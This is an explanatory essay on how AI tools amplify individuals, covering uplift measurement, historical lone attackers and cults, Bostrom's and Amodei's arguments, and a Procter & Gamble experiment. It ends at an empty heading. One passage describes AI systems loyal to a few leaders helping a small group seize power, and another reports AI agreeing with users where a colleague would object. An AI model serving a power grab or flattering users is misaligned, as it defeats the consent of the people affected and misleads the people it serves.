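# How AI tools amplify what one person can do, and the risks posed by small actors

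## What it means for AI to amplify one person

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools let one person do some kinds of work that used to need a team. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft text, analyse data, write software and carry out parts of a research project. People who want to do damage can use the same tools, so AI companies and governments study this as a safety problem as well as an economic one. Much of their concern is with small actors, meaning individuals or handfuls of people without the money, staff or protection of a state or a large organisation. A few such people have a motive to cause serious harm but have so far lacked the ability.

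### What a team supplies

Most obviously, a person working alone has fewer hours than a team. A team also offers specialist knowledge that no single member has, colleagues who catch each other's mistakes, and someone to coordinate the work by dividing it and making the parts fit together.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of specialists. In its model of a firm, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is weighted towards the weaker skill. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while equal numbers of coders and writers average 5 in each skill and have a competence of 5. If AI raised a lone coder's writing score from 1 to 5, the same formula would give a competence of 6.4. Doubling the coding score instead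 would raise competence only from 1.8 to 1.9. If real work resembles this model, people working alone gain most from AI that improves their weakest skills.

Teams also need coordination that a person working alone does not. Imas and colleagues point out that two people can hold a whole design in mind, but twenty people in subteams spend more time in meetings and lose information at every handoff. AI therefore does not have to replace all of a team's work, because some of that work was managing the team itself.

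*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital-signature service that Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, had planned as about 18 weeks' work for four people. One engineer with four AI agents delivered it in nine weeks. Most of the saving came from coordination, because questions between disciplines that used to wait days for a meeting now took minutes. Vague instructions produced unusable code whichever tool the engineer used. Checking still relied on human expertise. The agents wrote tests, but the engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank, and could tell good output from bad. An accessibility specialist from outside the project also signed off each feature, and the one defect found after validation was an accessibility bug. The evidence is limited to a single project, with data collected by the engineer and compared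 with a plan and past work, so it shows that this result is possible but not how common it is.

What AI adds differs by type of work. In drafting, it mainly saves time. In analysis, it also supplies knowledge from other specialties. In a field experiment at Procter & Gamble by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, individuals with AI matched teams without it. In coding, AI saves time, supplies some specialist knowledge and does some of the testing. In research, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. AI's effect on research speed is easier to measure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomised study in which five people reproduced the computations behind 20 published papers faster with AI agents, but all five were co-authors of the study and nobody checked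 whether the reproductions were correct.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot returns text that the user has to act on. An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps using software tools, with little human direction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools (code, files, browsers and outside services). Agents range from those that propose each action for approval to those that run continuously unless a person stops them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can explain a strategy and an agent can place the trades. *The second half of harness design* (2026) describes how agents can also split a job among subagents, choose the next step from the results so far and keep notes from one session to the next. In one of its examples, an agent keeps a repository of biological data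 current by finding new datasets, extracting their descriptions and processing them.

The move from chatbots to agents matters more to someone working alone than to a large organisation. With a chatbot, the person still has to handle every step, so their working hours limit how much they can do. An agent can work overnight, or several can work at once, and the person becomes something like a manager.

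Agents are much worse at managing each other. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which groups of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they took conflicting actions, lost context and checked work badly. Researchers at OpenAI had thousands of agents working on open mathematical problems and found it hard to get them to divide the work productively. A lone user therefore gains many hours of work but still does much of the coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that five engineers with agents can match fifty without them, because fewer people have to coordinate with each other, but nobody has measured this effect.

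### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than similar people do without it. The people without AI can usually still use the ordinary internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, which is relative uplift. Absolute uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without AI, in percentage points.

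Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people succeed at a difficult task without AI and 40 out of 1,000 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, a rise of two percentage points, and 96% of people still fail with AI. The invented cases below show how little a ratio or a percentage-point difference conveys on its own.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
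|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 times | 2 points | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 times | 40 points | 400 |
| 50% | 52% | 1.04 times | 2 points | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | no finite ratio | 2 points | 20 |

Vaccaro and colleagues treat the last row as a separate warning sign because people who could not do the task at all now sometimes can. How much twenty extra successes matter depends on the task and on how many people try it.

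Published figures need the same care. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI, which is slightly more than three times as high, or about 12 percentage points higher. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of accuracy.

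Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use it for any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement between versions of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company framework for setting its danger thresholds at "material uplift" without defining how much is material.

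Measuring what people can do without AI is getting harder. Search engines now have AI built in and web pages contain AI-written text, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that a comparison group with "only the internet" may also be getting AI help. In coding, the problem is that many developers don't want to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in February on a follow-up to its study of experienced software developers. In early 2025, those developers had taken 19% longer with AI than without, while believing that it sped them up. In the follow-up, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. But 30% to 50% of participants had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and METR considers the result unreliable and thinks it probably understates the time saved. *Cyborg evals*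 proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one, which would track progress but would not show what people could do without AI.

### Four comparisons that get confused

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same kind of person can do without it. Public debate often shifts to comparing the person using AI with an expert, a team, or the standalone model (the AI doing the task by itself). These comparisons answer different questions and can lead to opposite conclusions.

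On one multiple-choice test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the internet scored 0.10 out of 1, novices with AI 0.41, and experts without AI 0.31. Novices thus scored about four times as high with AI. They also beat the experts, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, and in practice an expert may use AI too. Standalone models also averaged 0.41, which suggests that the novices added almost nothing to what the models could do alone.

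Vaccaro and colleagues use a second ratio, which they call synergy. It is the score of the person with AI divided by the person's score alone or the AI's score alone, whichever is higher. Here it is about 1. On a molecular biology test it falls to about 0.5, because novices with AI scored 0.25 while the models alone scored 0.49, so adding the novices lowered the score. On a third, more open-ended test, novices with AI scored 0.28, higher than the best model's 0.21.

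None of this shows how one person compares with a team, such as a laboratory, which is harder to beat than a single expert. Imas and colleagues show that in their model, a group of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person.

### Amplification and superhuman capability

AI amplifies a person when the result still depends on that person's skill and effort, as it clearly did for the engineer at the Brazilian bank. AI has superhuman capability when the result exceeds what any expert could do, no matter who asks for it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is close to a pure example of superhuman capability because a student and a professor who enter the same sequence get the same prediction.

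One way to tell whether AI is amplifying a user's skill or doing the work itself is to give the same AI to a skilled and an unskilled user, as *We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends. If the skilled user does much better, the AI is amplifying skill. If both do equally well, the model is doing the work, though it may be no better than an ordinary specialist. Access to a model at that level could still be enough for a novice with bad intentions to cause harm.

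The skill floor is the least skill a person needs to complete a task. When AI lowers this floor, more people can attempt the task. People often say instead that AI "raises the floor", by which they mean that the weakest performers do better. The skill ceiling is the best result that the most skilled people can reach, and raising it lets a few people do what nobody could do before.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps novices or experts more. Vilas Boas and colleagues cite a trial with 4,867 software developers in which the gains went mostly to junior staff, but *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues that AI currently widens the gap between skilled and unskilled workers. Both could be right, since using a tool that completes lines of code takes less skill than directing and checking a set of agents.

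### What models could do by December 2026

Imas and colleagues judge that by late 2026 AI models matched or exceeded human performance in many fields but still coordinated poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more concrete measure. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in a set, mostly software work, then fits a curve that relates this time to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

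Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for early 2026. At a 50% chance of success, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% chance, the horizon fell to about an hour and a half. METR judged that the companies' internal models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours, and newer models have come out since. Someone who hands over ten 12-hour jobs at 50% odds should expect about five failures and has to identify them. Some failures look like successes. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed. The human task times are also uncertain, since METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

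### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests of standalone models are easy to repeat with every new release. They show what is available to a user, but not whether the user would manage to get it.

Controlled experiments can show that AI caused a difference. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run such experiments and collected reasons for caution. Students or professionals have to stand in for attackers, because researchers cannot recruit real ones. A study can test only a few of the routes to a harmful result, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Results also depend on the participants' skill with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological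 laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict.

Results by individuals prove that something is possible, but they have no comparison group, and the many people who tried the same thing and failed rarely write about it. People can also produce more without achieving proportionally more. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the other parts of a project limit the gains from faster coding. If coding took half of the time and the rest could not speed up, even instant coding would only double the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

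Investigated crimes are the only evidence about people who really meant harm and acted on it. They exclude offenders who escaped notice, and investigators can seldom establish what an offender would have managed without AI. Arguments about motive and opportunity can identify a danger before any case exists, but they do not measure its size. Experts try to estimate that size, including for disasters that have never happened, but any weakness in the experiments and cases they have in mind also weakens their estimates.

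## Why motivated individuals are treated as a separate risk

To kill large numbers of people, someone has to both want to and be able to. Few people meet either condition, and those who are able may be especially unlikely to want to, because the training that makes a person capable of such harm also tends to bring a career and a settled life. This protection weakens if AI gives the ability to people who so far have only the wish. This is the main argument for treating motivated individuals as a separate risk from states and armies, and it predates today's AI models.

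### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In the twentieth century, he wrote, nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected the genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) of the twenty-first century to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction. The damage could also spread without further effort from the attacker because an organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself.

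Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. After recalling a novel in which a grieving biologist releases a plague, Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." The essay also predicted a breakthrough in molecular machines within about 20 years, but none had come by 2020. Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough was doubtful even in 2000, because a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had already spent years trying and failing to turn knowledge into a working biological weapon.

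*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the argument more precise. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

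Bostrom calls the people who would use such a technology the "apocalyptic residual". They would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he gives no data for the figure.

The more damage a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a disease that could kill billions after a single release, only one team has to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology is possible.

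Joy and Bostrom were mainly concerned with technologies that would themselves become easy to use. In the second part of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could put difficult technologies within reach of ordinary people. The essay came out on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

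Amodei suggests that the ability and the motive to kill many people may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and patience. A capable AI model could give the loner the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint. It could guide that person through a complicated project over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer.

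In the terms used earlier, this is a fall in the skill floor. Amodei adds that AI may raise the ceiling by helping malicious experts do more damage. He worries most about biology, because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against, but his reasoning applies to any field where causing great destruction currently requires a lot of skill. His position gives him unusual knowledge of what AI models can do, as well as a commercial interest in how governments respond to them.

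### Counting the people who have both

Some invented numbers help to show which part of the argument matters most. Take a country of 100 million adults in which one person in a million, or 100 people, wants to cause mass deaths. One person in 10,000, or 10,000 people, has the skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.01.

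Roughly one such country in a hundred would contain a person with both.

Now suppose that motive is ten times rarer among the skilled, at one in ten million. The expected number of skilled people with the motive falls to 0.001. Then suppose that AI gives the ability to a tenth of everyone else, about 10 million people, regardless of what they want. Motive is as common among them as in the general population, so about 10 of them have both the ability and the motive.

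| Situation | People with the ability | Expected number who also have the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Rare ability, unrelated to motive | 10,000 experts | 0.01 |
| Rare ability, motive ten times rarer among experts | 10,000 experts | 0.001 |
| AI extends the ability to a tenth of everyone else | 10,000 experts and about 10 million others | 0.001 experts and about 10 others |

Almost all of the increase comes from people who were not experts. Making the experts twice as capable would not change the count, although an attack by one of them might be worse. The negative correlation matters less than Amodei suggests in his essay, because it makes the starting figure ten times lower but the final figure is about 10 with or without it.

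The number of people who gain the ability matters much more. If AI gave it to one person in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the expected number would be about 0.1. Amodei's estimate of the models available in January 2026 was narrower than his general argument. He thought they were probably approaching the point where they could help someone who has a science or engineering degree but no biology degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon. He was assuming a model without the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers use as safeguards against misuse. People with science or engineering degrees greatly outnumber virologists, but they are still a minority, and many have careers to lose too.

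The chance of an attack depends on both how many people are capable of one and how often they act. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a simple model based on the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation (E) and the chance that each of them does so in a given year (P). The chance that the civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

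The same formula works for smaller disasters. If each of the ten people in the example had a 1% chance per year of trying and succeeding, the chance of at least one attack would reach 50% in about seven years. With an average of 0.001 such people, reaching 50% would take about 70,000 years.

Sotos made a rough estimate of E by counting the people who had written at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which came to about 180,000. With that many able people, a chance of only 1 in 26 million per person per year would reduce the median survival time to a century. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are close to guesses. Publishing on genetics does not prove that someone could make and release a weapon that nobody has yet described. The model also assumes that people act independently and that the first attempt always works. Fuller risk models treat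 how often people try, how often they succeed, and how much harm follows as separate factors.

Halving the number of people with the motive in the invented country would lower the expected number of people with both from 10 to 5, but the chance that at least one exists would still be above 99%.

Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one willing person or thousands, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then prevents a disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude and about 5% if it spans six. These percentages match the figures Bostrom gives.

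### Accomplices, deterrence and warning signs

A person working alone has fewer resources than a group but avoids several things that stop groups. A conspiracy needs recruits, any of whom may refuse, lose their nerve or go to the police. Its members also have to meet, send messages and move money, which investigators can notice.

Threats also work less well against individuals than against governments. A government can deter another by threatening its territory or leaders, but it has little leverage over someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't mind prison. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if police were certain to catch every attacker, because some people would go ahead anyway.

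Kaczynski's case supports the claim that lone attackers are hard to find. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), he told nobody about his crimes. Over 17 years his bombs killed three people and injured 24. The task force grew to more than 150 full-time investigators, analysts and others, who examined every recovered bomb component and studied the victims' lives. This helped little because he took care to leave no forensic evidence and picked his victims at random through library research.

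Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was identified because he sent the authorities a 35,000-word essay on the ills of modern society in 1995. After newspapers printed it, his brother David gave investigators a description of him, along with letters and documents that matched the essay's style. A lone attacker who didn't want an audience, or had no family, might have stayed free for longer.

Kaczynski's case is weaker evidence for Joy's remark about molecular biology. He was highly intelligent and had years to learn, yet he used only bombs that he mailed or delivered himself. Nobody knows whether he lacked the means to kill thousands or did not want to.

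Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who worked on defences against biological weapons, is the closest example of an expert with a motive. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

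Reaching that conclusion took years. In 2011 the Justice Department said the investigation had taken 600,000 investigator hours and over 10,000 witness interviews. Investigators had earlier tried to build a case against another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Ivins denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and that his family and some friends still believed him innocent. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

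If the official finding is right, Ivins did alone what a large organisation had failed to do a few years earlier. He had long training and worked in a specialised laboratory, and AI might supply some of the training but not the laboratory.

Amodei treats Kaczynski and Ivins as rare exceptions to the rule that capable people don't want to cause mass harm. Two cases can't establish that rule, because doing so would require knowing how common the motive is among experts and among everyone else, and nobody has measured either. A negative correlation between ability and motive is plausible for the reasons Amodei gives, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

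AI can also reduce the need for accomplices. Someone without the right skills used to have to recruit a person who had them, and that person could say no. An AI model that a company runs on its own computers can still provide a similar check, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and can watch for misuse. The check is much weaker for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

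### What Aum Shinrikyo failed to do

Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative case because it had nearly everything that a lone attacker lacks. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. Much of what researchers know about its weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the research, summarises the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

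By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, and as far as anyone can tell it harmed no one. Members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill either.

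The cult also pursued chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Amodei gives 14 dead and "hundreds" injured. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

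Bleek blames Aum's failure on the cult's bungling as much as on the difficulty of the task. The head of the programme also lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily pass on in writing. Aum's failure is therefore evidence against Joy's claim that written knowledge is enough. It also gives some support to Amodei, since the cult had motive, money and staff but lacked practical ability. An adviser that could spot mistakes and suggest corrections might have helped the cult more than another thousand members.

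But the cult failed at several points, and Bleek thinks further obstacles would have stopped it even if it had overcome the first. Suppose a project has four stages and a group has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing the project is one in 10,000. Help that makes one stage certain raises this to one in 1,000, while help that gives the group a one-in-two chance at every stage raises it to one in 16. By this reasoning, an AI model that gives moderate help throughout a project is much more dangerous than one that solves a single hard step.

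Aum's size also created a risk of informers. After a member died in an accident and the cult secretly disposed of the body, his best friend became disillusioned and tried to leave, and the cult killed him. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out crimes, and Bleek suggests that these crimes held the group together, because anyone who left was already implicated. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. A group can manage this risk through violence and secrecy, but a person acting alone does not have to.

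The police had several chances to discover the programme. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase without realising that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the site. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, and officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. The cult's size gave the authorities more to notice than an individual would have, although they did not follow it up.

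### How many people would try

Some doubt that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) noted that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these.

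The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in damage by small actors and pointed out that heavier weapons need large support teams. If the need for a team has kept the worst weapons away from individuals, tools that replace part of a team could weaken that barrier. Hanson's challenge still applies to anyone who says this has already happened.

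Forecasts in this field have a poor record. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* notes that after the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without such an attack. This may be because hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, or because those who did were unable to. Spreading the ability would make much difference only in the second case.

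Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is the gap between possible and actual misuse. Most individual attackers, he writes, are disturbed and unpredictable. They may not want a weapon that could infect them, doesn't suit their military fantasies or can't single out the people they hate. A project that takes months also requires patience, even with guidance from an AI model. In the invented country, if only one in a hundred of the ten people with both motive and ability had that patience, the expected number with all three would be 0.1.

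Amodei replies that motives can change and that not every attacker is a disturbed loner. The hijackers of 11 September 2001, for example, put a great deal of time and effort into their plan. Only one motivated attacker also has to succeed. Amodei does not expect biological attacks as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one when the chances are added up over a few years and millions of people. This is a reasonable case for precautions, but it gives no way to tell whether the risk is one in ten or one in a thousand.

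A related objection is that attackers prefer simple methods. Kaczynski used bombs throughout, and Aum fell back on chemical weapons when its biological ones failed. An attacker who can get a gun has little reason to spend months in a makeshift laboratory. But how simple a method is depends on the help available, and some attackers have wanted to do more than they could. Bleek mentions Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, whose manifesto advocated biological weapons, although no evidence has emerged that he could make them. According to Amodei, some attackers had used AI models by January 2026, but not for biology. The objection seems right for people who simply want to kill those around them, but it is weaker for the few who want to kill as many people as possible.

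### Whether skill and defence will hold

The failure of Aum's biological programme suggests that the need for tacit knowledge might protect the public even if AI models can supply every relevant fact. Amodei replies that sceptics have had to retreat before. He writes that in 2023 they said models added nothing to a Google search, and later said models could explain the theory but not help with the whole process. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

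A relative uplift, such as a doubling or tripling, means little without the starting rate. But the reply is right that tacit knowledge would be less of a barrier if a model could respond to problems as they arise. Laboratory experiments are needed to test whether beginners can turn such advice into competent work.

Defenders can use AI too. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and in Sotos's model better defences would reduce the number of people able to carry out an attack. Amodei hopes for earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. But he thinks biology favours the attacker, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

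A single person might carry out an attack with AI, but defending a country still takes health services, factories and governments, which AI may not speed up as much. Even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers, there could be a dangerous period before defences are in place.

### Individuals and powerful groups

States, companies and small groups inside them may be a greater danger than any outsider. Amodei writes that people should probably worry substantially more about the misuse of AI to seize power than about destruction by individuals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group take over a country. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace those soldiers and officials.

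The argument about powerful actors resembles the one about lone attackers, because in both cases AI removes the need for other people's consent. But a head of government or a company executive already has money, staff and legal authority, and so is not a small actor in the sense used here. There are also far fewer powerful actors. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million of the leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of such leaders would not be very alarming, but the same proportion becomes alarming when millions of people have the ability. The danger from powerful actors comes mainly from incentives that could tempt ordinary people in their position, such as the fear that a rival will strike first.

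The remedies therefore differ, and they can conflict. Treaties and deterrence can influence a few governments but not an unknown person with nothing to lose. Bostrom's general answer to the danger from individuals is policing intensive enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software reports suspicious behaviour to officials. He says little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. Such a system would give its operators the kind of control a small group would need to seize power. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

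Narrower measures carry less of this risk. Amodei favours safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Bostrom also suggests closer checks on people who apply to work in certain laboratories. These checks could help in the first years of a dangerous technology, while only specialists can use it.

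## Workplace experiments: one person with AI against a team

The argument about lone attackers depends on AI being able to substitute for colleagues and training. Researchers have tested both ideas in ordinary workplaces, where they can recruit hundreds of professionals and compare individuals with teams.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company. They analysed the work of 791 employees, who had worked at the company for about 11 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair consisted of a commercial specialist and someone from research and development. Most partners did not know each other, and they worked online.

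Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The problem might call for a new product, new packaging or a better way to sell something in shops. Participants came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a detailed proposal. Those with AI had an hour's training and used a tool built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model already a year old.

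Experts with business and technical backgrounds scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them or whether AI had helped. On average, more than three experts scored each proposal. The table gives quality in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores varied among people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | People | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
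|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 230 | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 252 | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 would move a proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. People working alone with AI scored 0.13 higher than pairs without it, but that difference is about as large as the standard error of each estimate, so it is safest to conclude only that one person with AI roughly matched a pair without it. Pairs gained less from AI than individuals did, and their gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

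Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the benefit came from replacing a teammate. AI added about 0.15 to the score of pairs, who already had a teammate. If AI gives the same general help to someone working alone, that help would account for about 40% of the lone worker's gain, and the other 60% would come from AI doing what a teammate normally does. They call this split indicative because pairs and individuals used the tool differently.

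An earlier working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, based on 776 of the participants, includes figures for time, which the journal article does not. Compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without it, so each of their proposals required about twice as many working hours. One person with AI therefore matched a pair without AI using about two-fifths of the labour.

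AI also made the proposals more than twice as long, but two findings suggest that the judges were not just rewarding length. Longer proposals did not score better among people without AI, and AI users' first five ideas were better on average even before anyone had written them up in full. The judges saw no significant difference in the proposals' feasibility.

### Specialists, ideas and choices

Without AI, commercial staff working alone tended to propose commercial ideas, and technical staff tended to propose technical ones. With AI, both groups proposed roughly the same mix of the two. Pairs without AI also produced a mix overall, but each proposal tended to be either commercial or technical, probably because one partner dominated.

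AI also helped people who rarely worked on new products. Working in a pair with someone equally inexperienced barely improved their results (0.02), but working alone with AI improved them by 0.32, to the level of pairs that included at least one person who did this work regularly.

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce top proposals. About 15% of theirs ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. If it is real, working with a human colleague makes a top proposal more likely even for someone who has AI, a benefit that average scores don't show.

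AI users were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree with its users where a colleague would object, and that people may think less deeply about ideas they did not fully develop themselves. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because their options were better.

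### Why one person can't replace a department

The benefit of a second person, which AI matched, was small. A second person raised quality by about 6%, and AI raised it by just under 10%. A department's advantage over one person is much larger, and most of it comes from work that the experiment left out. Procter & Gamble has about 7,000 research and development staff who turn proposals into products. Nobody in the experiment had to build a prototype or start again when one failed.

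A one-day task also requires little coordination. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the workshops did not capture the prolonged coordination and repeated rework of normal projects, and that larger teams might give different results. Over months, a team can divide the work, pursue several lines of work at once and replace a member who leaves. The experiment can't show whether one person with AI could match that.

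The participants also knew the business well and had the company's usual data, so AI had to supply only a second person's contribution. An outsider with no experience of the field would need AI to supply both people's contributions.

The experiment may understate what AI can do now. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study with Dell'Acqua and others, points out in his account of it that GPT-4 was already behind newer models when the working paper appeared and that most participants had little practice using it. Better models could close more of the gap between one person and a pair, but testing one person against a department would still require a longer and larger task. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, though Mollick writes that the company had no control over the results.

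### Working outside one's own field

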